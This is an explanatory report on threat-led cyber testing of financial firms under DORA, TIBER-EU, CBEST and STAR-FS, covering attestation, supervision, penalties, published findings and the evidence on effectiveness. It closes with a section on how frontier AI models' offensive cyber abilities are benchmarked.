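The ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) provides templates for the attestation. The test starts on the date of the notification letter and ends when the firm delivers the summary. If Halden delivers its summary on the last permitted day, its attestation will show a test from 1 March 2027 to 27 June 2028, although the attack lasted 84 days. Before the authority issues the attestation, the test manager consults the control team and both providers, then gives an expert opinion on whether the test qualifies.

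The ECB's templates also include the critical functions that the firm left out of scope, which Annex VIII doesn't require. Without this addition, a reader of Halden's attestation wouldn't know that the company had two more critical functions.

The attestation doesn't have to include which flags the testers reached, what weaknesses they found, what help they received or how long the defenders took to notice them. If the testers had reached all of Halden's flags in the first week, the attestation could have contained the same facts. The authority examines the remediation plan before it issues the attestation, but doesn't wait for the repairs.

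An attestation is therefore reliable evidence that a firm had a proper test, but not that the firm is secure. A bank that told its customers it had "passed" would be misleading them. The attestation still has some value, because a firm that has never had a proper test may have no idea how far an intruder could get.

The length of the attack phase can also mislead readers, because it includes any limited purple teaming, which Annex VIII doesn't require the attestation to mention. A reader who sees 84 days might assume the attack was secret throughout.

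A smaller problem is that Annex VIII cites the wrong provision for the exception for underqualified providers. It cites Article 5(3), but Article 5 of the published regulation has only two paragraphs, and the exception is in Article 7(2). The ECB's template for DORA tests repeats the error, so an authority that copied it would certify whether a firm had used Article 5(3), which doesn't exist.

National law may treat the attestation as an administrative decision, which a firm could appeal. The ECB advises authorities to check this and, if necessary, add information about the right to appeal.

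### Recognition in other countries

An attestation is mainly useful because it saves a firm from repeating the test for another authority. Halden's payment engine, payout system and transaction database also serve shops in the neighbouring country, so testing the same systems again a few months later would cost a lot and reveal little.

The neighbouring authority chose to observe Halden's test, so it is entitled to the scope document, the summary report, the remediation plan and the attestation. Assigning a test manager would have given it more influence, but the home authority would still have made the decisions. The European Commission lets the lead authority limit how many authorities take part, because a test with eight test managers could become unworkable.

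An authority that wasn't involved can rely on the attestation too. The ECB recommends that the firm also share its summary and remediation plan, provided the authorities have agreed to exchange results. This makes sense because the other authority may care about different functions. It can accept that Halden had a valid test and still ask why the test didn't cover a service its own country depends on.

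Recognition between the EU and the UK is harder. UK and foreign authorities can share a test if they agree on the procedure before the first meeting with the firm, but the Bank of England's guide doesn't describe a way to convert a finished EU test into a CBEST assessment. A firm that chose providers without CBEST accreditation for its test in Frankfurt couldn't meet CBEST's minimum criteria afterwards.

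### Learning and supervision

Test managers can give better advice if firms are open with them. A bank might hesitate to admit to an official who will inspect it next month that half its alarms don't work. This is one reason the European Commission advises that test managers shouldn't also supervise the firm during a test. The advice appears in a recital, which explains the law but doesn't impose a duty, and it makes an exception for authorities that lack staff or expertise.

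The ECB's test team belongs to the department that carries out on-site inspections, while a separate team supervises each bank. The test team consults the supervisors about which banks to test and what each test should cover. According to the responsibility matrix in the ECB's guide, the supervisors then have no formal role until the end, when they receive the results and take charge of the follow-up. Outside the ECB, TIBER-EU lets each authority decide how much to involve supervisors, so they may follow the entire test in one country and have no part in it in another.

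In the UK, by contrast, one of CBEST's minimum criteria is that supervisors can oversee the results and the remediation plan throughout the test.

The EU's separation is weaker than it sounds because every bank knows that its supervisors will eventually see the results, and so is still tempted to make those results look good. The separation does allow franker conversations during the test. It also helps protect secrecy, since supervisors who regularly visit a bank can't accidentally reveal what they haven't been told.

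Separation also makes the results easier to misunderstand. A supervisor who first learned of Halden's test from the summary might conclude that any thief could redirect a shop's money, and overlook the four weeks in which the testers failed to get in. The Commission therefore wants test managers to work closely with supervisors on the summary and the remediation plan. UK supervisors are less likely to make this mistake because they are involved from the start, but their involvement gives banks a reason to be guarded from the first day.

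Keeping the roles apart seems worthwhile where an authority has enough staff, but it only helps if the bank is willing to be open. Rules that give regulators the testers' own findings, such as the UK's right to see drafts, also work when the bank would rather hide something.

### STAR-FS, the version that firms run themselves

UK regulators can't follow every financial firm through a test that lasts nine months or more, so they offer a lighter scheme for firms that are less important to the financial system. The scheme, STAR-FS (Simulated Targeted Attack & Response for the Finance Sector), was introduced in 2024. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide* (2024) describes it as replicating CBEST's rigorous approach, with firms managing the tests themselves.

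Much of the method is the same, and both providers need accreditation, although it comes from CREST instead of the Bank. The main difference is how much the regulator sees:

| | CBEST | STAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The regulator, with the firm organising the work | The firm |
| What the regulator receives | The full reports, without sensitive details | Executive summaries of the scope, intelligence and test reports, and the full remediation plan |
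| If the firm disagrees with a finding | It can discuss inaccuracies with the regulator | It can add caveats before the regulator receives the reports |
| Capability assessments | Compulsory | Optional |
| Where providers report manipulation by the firm | To the regulator | To CREST |

The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Regulator Summary* (2024) sets out the contents of the regulator's package. Since the regulator normally sees only summaries of the test, it depends heavily on how the firm and its providers write them. It can ask about a caveat in a summary much more easily than about a finding left out of the executive summary.

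A firm can start a STAR-FS test whenever it likes, and the regulators may recognise it as a supervisory assessment, provided the firm tells them about the test, lets them comment on the scope, and sends them the remediation plan at the end. These conditions take little of the regulators' time and still let them object if the firm leaves out its most important service. But the firm doesn't need their approval for the scenarios, so it could still pick an attacker that is easy to defend against.

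## What happens to a firm that tests badly or not at all

A firm's test can go wrong in four ways. The testers may get in, the firm may break the rules of the test, it may leave the weaknesses unrepaired, or it may refuse to test at all. Regulators treat these very differently:

| What goes wrong | EU firm under DORA | UK firm under CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| The testers reach their flags | No penalty for the result, but the firm must repair the weaknesses | The same |
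| The firm breaks the rules of the test | The authority can refuse the attestation, and the ECB can make a significant bank start again | There is no attestation to refuse, but regulators can ask for more testing |
| The firm doesn't repair the weaknesses | Orders, public statements and fines | Formal requirements, an outside review, and fines for breaking a rule |
| The firm refuses to test | The same penalties as for other breaches of DORA | CBEST has no penalty of its own, so regulators rely on their general powers |

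### When the testers get in

Halden Payments' testers reached two of their three flags. Halden doesn't have to pay a fine for that, because DORA requires firms to have the test but doesn't require them to withstand the attack.

A bad result can still have consequences. The ECB wants the test to be "an effective supervisory tool", so a bank that performs badly can expect harder questions from its supervisors. Banking law also lets supervisors require a bank with weak risk controls to hold more capital.

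The test might also uncover a breach of another rule. DORA requires firms to limit system access to what people need for legitimate work, and Halden's disputes staff had rights in the payout system that they didn't need. The authority could penalise Halden for that, because DORA's articles on testing and penalties don't protect a firm whose own test revealed the problem. But an authority setting a penalty should consider how well the firm cooperated, so a firm that reports a weakness openly and repairs it quickly has a good case for leniency.

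### When the firm breaks the rules of the test

Under the ECB's procedure, a test manager who sees a risk of non-compliance at a significant bank first tells the control team lead, so that the bank can correct the problem. This works well for a missing document, but not if the bank's security chief has warned the blue team about the attack, because the blue team will already know about it.

If the bank can't fix the problems, the test manager informs the ECB's central test team, which can end the test and require the bank to repeat it. In exceptional cases, the ECB can refuse the attestation. The bank may then continue the test to learn from it, but the test won't count under DORA.

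Repeating the test would be a heavy burden, because the bank may have to pay twice for most of the work, which takes more than a year. The second test might also be less realistic, because the blue team would probably expect it.

The ECB's guide applies only to significant banks. Halden's national authority could also refuse an attestation, but the technical standards don't specify whether the firm would then have to repeat the test. To require a repeat, the authority would probably have to use its general powers.

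UK regulators don't issue an attestation that they could refuse to a firm that tests badly. The Bank of England expects firms to consider extending a test if the testers haven't fully carried out the scenarios. Participants must also follow up any anomalies immediately. If the regulators still didn't trust the result, they could ask for another test.

### When the firm doesn't repair the weaknesses

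DORA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2022) requires firms to have procedures to "prioritise, classify and remedy all issues" that their tests reveal, and a way to check that they have fully addressed every weakness. The law sets no deadline for repairs, so how quickly a firm makes them depends heavily on the dates in its own plan and on whether supervisors enforce those dates.

Halden promised to require a second approval for changes to shops' bank details by the end of July 2028. Suppose that it still hasn't done so in January 2029, because its engineers are afraid of crashing the old payout system. Article 50 of DORA gives the authority several powers:

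- It can demand documents, summon managers to explain the delay and inspect Halden's offices.
- It can order Halden to make the repair.
- It can take financial measures to make Halden comply, and impose the fines that national law allows.
- It can publish a statement that names Halden and describes the breach.

National law must also allow authorities to act against board members and other people responsible for a breach of the rules. The authority must give reasons for a penalty or an order to fix the breach, and the firm can appeal.

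When setting the penalty, the authority considers whether the breach was intentional or negligent, how serious it was and how long it lasted, among other factors. The test makes a long delay much harder to excuse. Before the test, Halden could truthfully say it didn't know that one employee alone could redirect a shop's money, but by January 2029 it would have known for about a year.

Authorities normally publish penalties on their websites, with the firm's name, once an appeal is no longer possible. Thieves could learn from Halden's penalty notice that its payout system still had a weakness. If publication would do disproportionate damage, the authority can delay it, leave out the name or publish nothing. In this case, it would be sensible to wait until Halden had fixed the weakness.

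UK regulators also concentrate on repairs. In its thematic report for 2023, the Bank of England said that the remediation plans agreed with supervisors would remain the "primary focus" for firms that had just had a test. CBEST has no penalties for ignoring a plan, so the regulators would have to use their general powers under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000:

- **Requirements.** Regulators can order a firm to do something or to stop doing it. For example, they could stop a payment firm from taking on new clients until it had repaired its systems.
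- **Skilled-person reviews.** Regulators can order a report from an outside expert at the firm's expense. This is useful for technical repairs, because supervisors don't have to take the firm's word that a repair works.
- **Fines.** Regulators can fine a firm that has broken one of their rules, such as the rules on risk management or operational resilience. The Act sets no maximum.

The operational resilience rules require firms to be able to keep their important business services running through severe but plausible disruption. A CBEST report showing that an intruder could stop a bank's payments would be relevant evidence of whether the bank meets this requirement, especially if the bank had done nothing about the problem for two years.

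Firms that haven't been tested are under less pressure to act on what others have learned. In the 2024 thematic report, regulators "strongly encourage" firms to use the findings, according to the Bank of England. The Bank's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) adds no new regulatory expectations.

### When the firm refuses to test

An EU firm breaches DORA if it refuses to test after its authority has told it to. Germany seems to consider this one of the most serious breaches. According to DLA Piper's *DORA Penalty Regimes* (2025), the highest German fine for individuals, EUR 5 million, applies only to breaches of the duty to carry out threat-led tests and of a provision on reports of serious IT incidents. DORA also lets countries use criminal penalties instead of administrative ones.

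The consequences are less clear if the authority never notifies a firm that it must test. DORA requires the selected firms to test at least every three years, but under the European Commission's standards a firm starts a test only after the authority notifies it. The authority would find it hard to justify fining a firm it had not notified.

Few firms are likely to refuse a test openly. It would be easier to submit documents late, or to keep finding reasons why no provider is suitable. Deadlines make stalling harder. For instance, if a firm hasn't submitted its scope document six months after the notification, the authority can show which rule it has broken.

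In the UK, regulators ask a bank to undergo a CBEST test, and there is no specific penalty for refusing. But banks have a general duty to be open and cooperative with their regulators, who could use their power to impose requirements. A refusal would probably also make supervisors suspect that the bank was hiding something.

### Why the maximum fine depends on the country

DORA requires national penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but doesn't set amounts for financial firms, so each country has chosen its own. DLA Piper compared the rules in November 2025. The table applies some of them to Halden, assuming annual turnover of EUR 100 million, and to a bank with turnover of EUR 1 billion.

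| Country | Maximum fine for a firm | Halden | The bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | CZK 50 million | about EUR 2 million | about EUR 2 million |
| Germany | EUR 5 million | EUR 5 million | EUR 5 million |
| Finland | 10% of turnover, but no more than EUR 10 million | EUR 10 million | EUR 10 million |
| Spain (draft law) | EUR 5 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher | EUR 5 million | EUR 50 million |
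| Sweden | EUR 1 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher | EUR 10 million | EUR 100 million |
| Italy | EUR 20 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher | EUR 20 million | EUR 100 million |

In Spain and Sweden, the limit can be higher still if the firm profited enough from breaking the rules. France had no DORA penalties at the time. Portugal has since adopted a maximum penalty of EUR 5 million, 10% of turnover or three times the firm's gain from the violation, whichever is highest, according to the legal publisher Chambers.

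Although Finland and Sweden both use 10% of turnover, the bank could face a fine ten times as high in Sweden because Finland caps the amount. For a large bank, a maximum fine of EUR 2 million or EUR 5 million might well be less than the cost of the repairs, so the threat of a fine alone would give it little reason to make them.

These limits may matter less for the largest banks. The law that made the ECB a banking supervisor allows it to fine significant banks up to 10% of their turnover for breaches of directly applicable EU law, which includes DORA.

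### Daily penalties for critical suppliers

The EU did set a penalty amount for technology suppliers it has designated as critical to the financial sector. Each supplier is overseen by one of the EU's three financial supervisory agencies. If a supplier withholds information, obstructs an inspection or doesn't report what it has fixed, the agency must impose a daily penalty after at least 30 days' notice. The penalty can be up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

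For a cloud company with an annual turnover of EUR 36.5 billion, that is up to EUR 1 million a day, or about EUR 180 million over six months, which is only about 0.5% of its annual turnover.

The agency can't impose the daily penalty on a supplier just for ignoring its recommendations. If Halden's cloud provider were a critical supplier and refused to take part in the test, the agency could recommend that it cooperate, and could publish the provider's name if the provider gave no good reason for refusing. As a last resort, national authorities could order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service.

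That last power would be hard to use against a provider that many firms depend on. Halden's payment engine runs on the provider's computers, so a sudden suspension would cause the same disruption that the state-backed group in Halden's second scenario wants to cause. The authorities must consider this risk and give firms enough time to switch.

### A real UK fine

The case of the UK bank TSB shows how the regulators use their general powers. In 2018, TSB's move to a new IT platform seriously disrupted its services. In December 2022, the regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) imposed £29.75 million of this, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) imposed £18.9 million. According to the Bank of England, the total would have been £69.5 million if TSB hadn't agreed to settle.

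The fines were for TSB's handling of the migration, not for a CBEST result. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that TSB had broken two of its Fundamental Rules, one requiring firms to act with due skill, care and diligence, and the other requiring them to organise and control their affairs responsibly and effectively. Specific rules on operational resilience took effect only in 2022, after these events. The case therefore shows that UK regulators can punish poor management of technology without a specific rule on it, but it does not show that they would fine a bank because testers got into its systems.

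The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, about £82,000 after a discount. According to the Bank of England, one of his failings was assuring the board that a supplier was ready for the migration without properly considering whether to investigate further. An executive who assured a board, without checking, that the repairs after a CBEST test were complete might face a similar penalty.

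### No known fine over a threat-led test

No authority appears to have published a penalty for a poor, invalid or missing threat-led test under any of the three regimes. The Austrian Financial Market Authority did fine Western Union International Bank EUR 42,000 under DORA, but for repeatedly reporting serious IT incidents late (*FMA imposes sanction on Western Union International Bank GmbH*). The authority announced the fine on 14 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Western Union Pulls Plug on Digital Banking Service*.

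A late report is easier to prove than an inadequate repair, which may be why late reports led to a fine first. Tests under DORA are also still new. The detailed rules entered into force in July 2025, and a test that began then and took all the time allowed would have ended only in autumn 2026.

Firms may have faced consequences despite the lack of published fines. Supervisors can demand repairs privately, and the ECB has no duty to announce that it has refused an attestation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether firms generally follow the rules or authorities rarely enforce them.

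### Whether bad results should lead to penalties

The main argument against penalising bad results, as against a pass mark, is that firms would make the test easier. If Halden had been fined EUR 1 million for every flag its testers reached, it might have left its fragile payout system out of scope to avoid a fine. Nobody would then have learned that one employee could redirect the shops' money.

DORA, a European Union law, makes tests compulsory because, according to one of its recitals, vulnerabilities stay undetected where nobody has to test. Fines for bad results could cause some vulnerabilities to go undetected again.

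Finding weaknesses achieves little if firms don't repair them. Halden would have to pay now for a risky change to old software, to prevent a theft that might never happen. If the theft did happen, the shops would bear part of the harm. Halden could therefore decide that the repair isn't worth the money, even if it would be for Halden and the shops together.

The existing rules largely reconcile the two arguments by penalising firms for failing to fix weaknesses rather than for a bad result. A firm can control whether it makes the repairs it promised, but not how good the testers are. This seems the right approach, although firms still have some reason to hide weaknesses, because every finding obliges them to repair something and repairs cost money.

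It also works only if authorities check the repairs, because the next test may be three years away and may not cover the same function. An authority that took Halden's word for the repair in 2028 might not discover until 2031, or later, that the second approval never worked. The authority would then have good grounds for a fine, but a thief would have had years to find the same weakness.

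## What the tests have found and whether they improve security

Authorities keep individual test reports confidential, so outsiders rely on summaries. The most detailed come from the UK regulators, who publish an annual "thematic" report on the weaknesses that testers exploited in CBEST tests. The authorities behind TIBER tests have released estimates of staff time and some memorable examples, but hardly any statistics. No public study appears to compare firms that had a threat-led test with similar firms that didn't.

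### What testers find in UK firms

In each thematic report, the regulators group the findings from recent tests by subject. The 2025 report describes the most significant findings from 13 assessments (Bank of England, 2025). The 2023 and 2024 reports cover the "latest cycle" of tests but don't say how many tests that included.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | Not given | Not given | 13 |
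| Access | Weak access policies; critical systems that didn't require a second proof of identity | Excessive access rights; passwords in plain text; administrators who logged in with only a password | Excessive access rights; weak passwords; passwords in plain text |
| Networks | Too little separation between parts of the network | The same | The same |
| Staff | Too much technical detail online; passwords in internal files | The same, and staff who fell for deceptive messages | The same, and helpdesks that made few or no identity checks |
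| Detection and response | Missing logs; too few specialists | Poorly tuned alarms; failure to contain testers after noticing them | Poorly tuned alarms; network traffic that nobody inspected properly |

Most of these faults are basic, and they make each other worse. An intruder who finds a password in a spreadsheet can do much more with it if the account has excessive rights and nothing separates the office network from the payment systems.

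The regulators don't publish how many firms had each weakness, so a common one could have appeared at five of the 13 firms in 2025 or at twelve. It is also hard to tell whether a weakness that drops off the list has become rarer. In 2023 and 2024, the regulators listed the lack of a second proof of identity among the common gaps. The 2025 findings don't include it, although the regulators still recommend using a second proof. Firms may have fixed the problem, or the regulators may have chosen to write about something else.

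New findings are just as ambiguous. The 2025 CBEST report is the first to list helpdesks as a separate weakness. In the same report, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes Scattered Spider, a criminal group that has persuaded helpdesk staff to reset passwords. CBEST testers imitate active groups, so the new finding may mean that they phoned more helpdesks than before, not that helpdesks had become less secure.

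The scores for threat intelligence changed more clearly. In 2024, the Bank of England reported that firms scored lowest on both planning and carrying out their intelligence work. A year later, most firms scored highest on carrying it out, while planning remained the weakest area. The change could reflect real progress, but the scores start as self-assessments, and different firms may have taken part each year.

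The Bank of England's report for 2023 comes closest to a comparison. The Bank found that firms with more mature security were more likely to disrupt the most sophisticated or persistent attackers, and that secure configuration of basic systems stopped some of the simpler attacks. This suggests that the measures testers recommend are effective, but it doesn't show that firms adopt them because of a test.

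### What 469 successful tactics means

The regulators counted 469 "successful tactics" across the 2025 tests, or about 36 per test. They didn't publish the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. It would be 78% if the testers made 600 attempts and 16% if they made 3,000.

It also isn't clear what the regulators counted. The ATT&CK catalogue, which they used for the first time in this report, had only 14 tactics (attackers' goals) for company networks in 2025. If each tactic counted once per test, 13 tests could produce at most 182 successes. The regulators reported more than that, so they must have counted repeated successes, or counted techniques and called them tactics.

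Even a precise count would be a poor measure of how secure the firms were. A team might succeed at 36 small steps without getting near a payment system, or take control of one in only five. More useful figures would be how many flags the testers reached, how many of those they reached without a leg-up, and how long the defenders took to notice the testers, but the regulators published none of these.

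### What the TIBER authorities have published

The best examples come from Germany. In *TIBER-DE*, a presentation about the German version of the framework, Sinn (2022), an official at the country's central bank, described what testers had encountered:

- In several tests, they got in by trying the passwords "Corona21" and "Sommer21" ("Summer21") on many accounts.
- Employees propped doors open when they went out to smoke.
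- Staff identified intruders inside the building and then let them go.

Sinn concluded that detecting an attack doesn't mean stopping it. The UK regulators similarly reported in 2024 that some firms had noticed the testers but failed to contain them.

The number of tests is harder to find. The Deutsche Bundesbank refers only to "a number of tests" in Germany since 2020. *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019) reports that every institution in the Netherlands that the authorities considered critical to the financial system had completed a test by 2019. Across Europe, firms reportedly completed more than 100 TIBER tests before DORA applied. There appear to be no public figures on how often the testers reached their flags.

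Hielkema and Kleijmeer, who both worked at the Dutch central bank, DNB, explain that Dutch firms share lessons in small confidential meetings. Experts are willing to speak openly there because they decide on the spot what to reveal and don't have to put it in writing. This secrecy probably helps the firms learn from each other, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to analyse.

The authorities are satisfied with the results. De Nederlandsche Bank's *DNB oversees cyber resilience tests* credits the Dutch programme with "proven effectiveness", and Danmarks Nationalbank (2021) cited its "good experiences with the tests" to justify a decision about the Danish programme. Both banks know far more about the tests than outsiders do, but they also have a reason to think well of them because they run them.

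The behaviour of the Dutch firms is somewhat better evidence. They joined voluntarily, paid for their own tests and continued to support the programme when the authorities planned a second round for 2019 to 2021. They presumably found the first round useful, although they may also have been reluctant to refuse their central bank.

### Why the same weakness returns every year

Suppose that testers find passwords in shared folders at six out of ten banks in 2027, and again at six out of ten in 2028. A thematic report would describe the same weakness in both years, but there could be very different reasons for it:

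| What happened | Did security improve? |
|---|---|
| The testers returned to the same ten banks, and the six had done nothing | No |
| The testers went to ten other banks, while the first six removed all their passwords | Yes, at the six banks that repaired the fault |
| The testers returned to the same banks, which had removed 90% of the passwords, but used a new tool that quickly found the rest | Yes, though perhaps not against attackers with the same tool |

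The second explanation is often plausible. A CBEST test takes most of a year and firms don't normally have one every year, so two consecutive thematic reports may have few firms in common.

The scenarios change too. If testers imitate a criminal group one year and a dishonest employee the next, they start the second test inside the network and will find more internal weaknesses, even if the network is no less secure than before.

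Regulators could separate these explanations by publishing how many firms they had tested before and how many of the old weaknesses remained. This is harder because the Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change providers between tests and, in its 2025 report, promises closer scrutiny of those that don't. A new team is more likely to notice what the last one missed, but its results are harder to compare with the old ones. A firm could get both a fresh look and comparable results by asking the new team to repeat a few steps from the previous attack before trying its own methods.

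### Why tested firms are hard to compare with others

Authorities look for important firms to test, and they prefer ones that are ready. According to De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank's *When Will My Entity Learn the Most from a TIBER Test?*, a firm should already have a base level of security, so that the test produces a manageable number of findings. The average financial firm may therefore be easier to break into than the firms in these tests.

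Simply comparing tested firms with untested ones would be misleading. A large bank can afford better defences than a small one, but it also attracts more capable attackers. If a large bank suffered more attacks after its test than an untested small bank did, this wouldn't show the test had failed.

Researchers will also have few chances in Germany to compare a firm's security before and after its first test, because most firms that must test under DORA will already have had a test under the older TIBER-DE programme. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, expects DORA's tests to affect only a few companies, and considers a firm that has never had a TIBER-DE test highly unlikely to be among them.

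General data on bank security can't settle whether the tests improve security either. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the ECB's latest supervisory review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders. The figure is discouraging after years of voluntary tests, but the review covers much more than a test does, and the figure doesn't separate tested banks from untested ones.

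### A study of a related exercise

The best available evidence with a comparison group concerns the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test. All 109 participating banks answered a long questionnaire about how they would recover if an attacker had compromised their critical systems, and 28 of them also had to show that they could restore systems from backups. Nobody attacked the banks, but as in a threat-led test, there was no pass mark, each bank's results were confidential, and supervisors followed up on weaknesses.

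Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplining digital risk*, used confidential ECB data to test whether the exercise changed what banks spent on security. They used a statistical model to predict each bank's spending from its finances, technology and exposure to cyber risk. They classified the half of the banks that spent least relative to this prediction in 2020 and 2021 as "laggards", then compared them with the other half before and after the ECB announced the exercise in March 2023.

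Average security spending rose by about 45% after the announcement. This figure has no comparison group, so it could partly reflect growing worries about cyberattacks. But the laggards increased their spending by 81% relative to the other banks, and the effect was concentrated among laggards that supervisors followed up with intensively.

Some of that increase may have happened whatever supervisors did, because a bank that spends unusually little for two years may well spend more later. But laggards that received little attention from supervisors showed no significant change, which suggests that the attention mattered.

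The evidence that banks became more secure is much weaker:

| Change after the announcement | Laggards | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Successful cyberattacks | down 24% | down 3% |
| Losses from cyberattacks | down 34% | down 67% |
| Time to detect an attack | up 11% | down 26% |

None of the differences between the two groups is statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance. The data also end in 2024, and new security systems can take years to produce benefits.

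Threat-led tests probably make banks spend more too, since they draw supervisors' attention to specific weaknesses. They might also help banks spend the money better. A questionnaire could prompt Halden Payments to buy more security software, whereas its test showed that it needed a second approval for changes to bank details. But nobody has yet shown that the tests reduce successful attacks.

### Whether the tests are worth their cost

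Sinn estimates that a German TIBER test takes outside providers about 145 person-days: 25 for threat intelligence, 100 for the attack, and 20 for closure and overhead. At EUR 1,500 a day, their bill would be almost EUR 220,000, or about 0.2% of Halden's annual turnover of EUR 100 million.

The total cost is higher than Sinn's estimate, which doesn't include the firm's own staff or the repairs. A DORA test may also need more of the testers' time. If the minimum team of three worked full time for the minimum 12 weeks, the attack alone would take 180 person-days. Authorities need staff as well, though not many. A DNB official told the Dutch insurers' association, the Verbond van Verzekeraars, that DNB's test team had nine people.

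The Dutch pilot tests took six to nine months each. After them, DNB's team saved money by organising the general threat research centrally, so that each firm no longer had to pay for its own.

According to Sinn's presentation, a firm can have good rules without knowing whether people follow them. It may have a password policy but an administrator who stores passwords in plain text, or a procedure for urgent warnings but an analyst who doesn't pass one on. A 145-day test can reveal such lapses, so it may be useful even when a finding is as simple as somebody's password being "Sommer21".

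A routine check would find the weak passwords more cheaply, but only an attack that people believe is real would reveal whether the analyst passes on the warning and whether the defenders can remove an intruder they have noticed.

Another complaint is that a test shows a firm's security at only one moment. If Halden replaced its payout system a month after the test, many of the findings would be out of date, and the next test might be almost three years away. The Bank of England responds that firms should fix the underlying causes as well as the individual faults, and check that the fixes work in practice. If Halden regularly reviewed everyone's access rights, instead of only correcting those of its disputes staff, the new system would be safer too. The new system would still need ordinary tests before the next threat-led one, since it could have new faults.

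### The first tests under DORA

The first DORA tests have not produced any public results yet. In January 2026, the Austrian authorities announced that they had identified and informed the firms that must run the tests, and had completed a pilot phase, according to APA-OTS's *Cybersicherheit gestärkt*. They didn't disclose what the testers had found.

DORA has produced data that could later help show whether the tests improve security. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major IT incidents in 2025, or about 0.18 per firm, according to the National Law Review's *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA*. Only 10% were related to cybersecurity, and most of the others had causes such as system failures and problems at suppliers. Even excellent threat-led tests would therefore prevent only a small share of major incidents, but a single successful attack on a payment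 system could do more harm than many ordinary outages.

The low number of attacks also makes it hard to measure whether the tests work. At the average rate, 100 firms would have about five major cyber incidents in the three years between tests. If the tests prevented half of them, the number would fall to two or three, but a drop that small could also happen by chance. Large firms probably have more incidents than average, but researchers would still need data from many firms over many years.

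DORA's thresholds could provide a fairer comparison. A payment institution with EUR 155 billion of payments a year normally has to test, while one with EUR 145 billion doesn't, even though the two may be very similar. Few firms are that close to the threshold, so researchers would do better to compare how quickly the two groups detect intruders than to wait for successful attacks. Authorities could measure this by running the same short, secret exercise at firms in both groups.

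## How frontier AI models are tested for offensive cyber ability today

AI developers and government institutes publish many results on how well models can hack, while financial authorities publish almost no figures on how far testers get into banks. The AI results appear on the organisations' websites and in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Finding these scores is easier than working out what they mean for a real attack.

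Evaluators mainly test models on hacking puzzles, known flaws in real software, and simulated company networks. A few studies also measure how much a model helps a person.

### Isolated hacking exercises

In a capture-the-flag exercise, evaluators hide a piece of text, the "flag", on a computer with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The flag only proves that the model got in. Unlike a flag in a bank's test, it isn't connected to anything worth stealing.

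The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sorts these exercises into four levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each exercise tests a specific skill in isolation, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across many computers, so the 73% figure doesn't show how often the model could complete a real attack.

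AISI also expresses the results as a "time horizon". It estimates how long a human expert would need for each exercise, then calculates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase per year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, then exceeded this trend.

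The estimate is weakly supported for long tasks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the exercises and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six exercises take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can't tell whether the model's limit is 15 hours or 50.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) per exercise, partly to keep results comparable over time. Without that cap, the models would succeed so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

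### Flaws in real software

To break into real software, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Most tests in this group measure how well a model writes exploits, because evaluators can give it a known flaw and check whether its exploit works.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by an independent research organisation, describes about fifteen cyber tests, including these three:

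| Test | Flaws | What the model must do | Problem with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws | Crash the program through the flaw described | About 5% of the descriptions are too vague |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | Climb a 16-step ladder that ends with running its own code | Leading models have reached the top |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs | Run its own code through the flaw described | Only about 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this |

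The last column affects how a score should be read. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score on ExploitGym as 42.4%. If a perfect attacker could score only about 65%, Astra solved roughly two-thirds of what was possible, assuming OpenAI used the full test.

ExploitBench went out of date within weeks. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the most capable models could run their own code by exploiting about 20 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. By 1 September, Astra had a perfect score, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

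OpenAI didn't fully trust that result because a model may have seen public information about old flaws during training, so it built a new version of the test with 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws, which the test didn't require.

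A model's ability to find flaws is harder to measure. Leading models already scored close to the maximum on every test Epoch AI found of this ability in source code, so it counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations instead. In April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, the count was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above.

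However, Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Results from curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, support this. Its maintainers had already used other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

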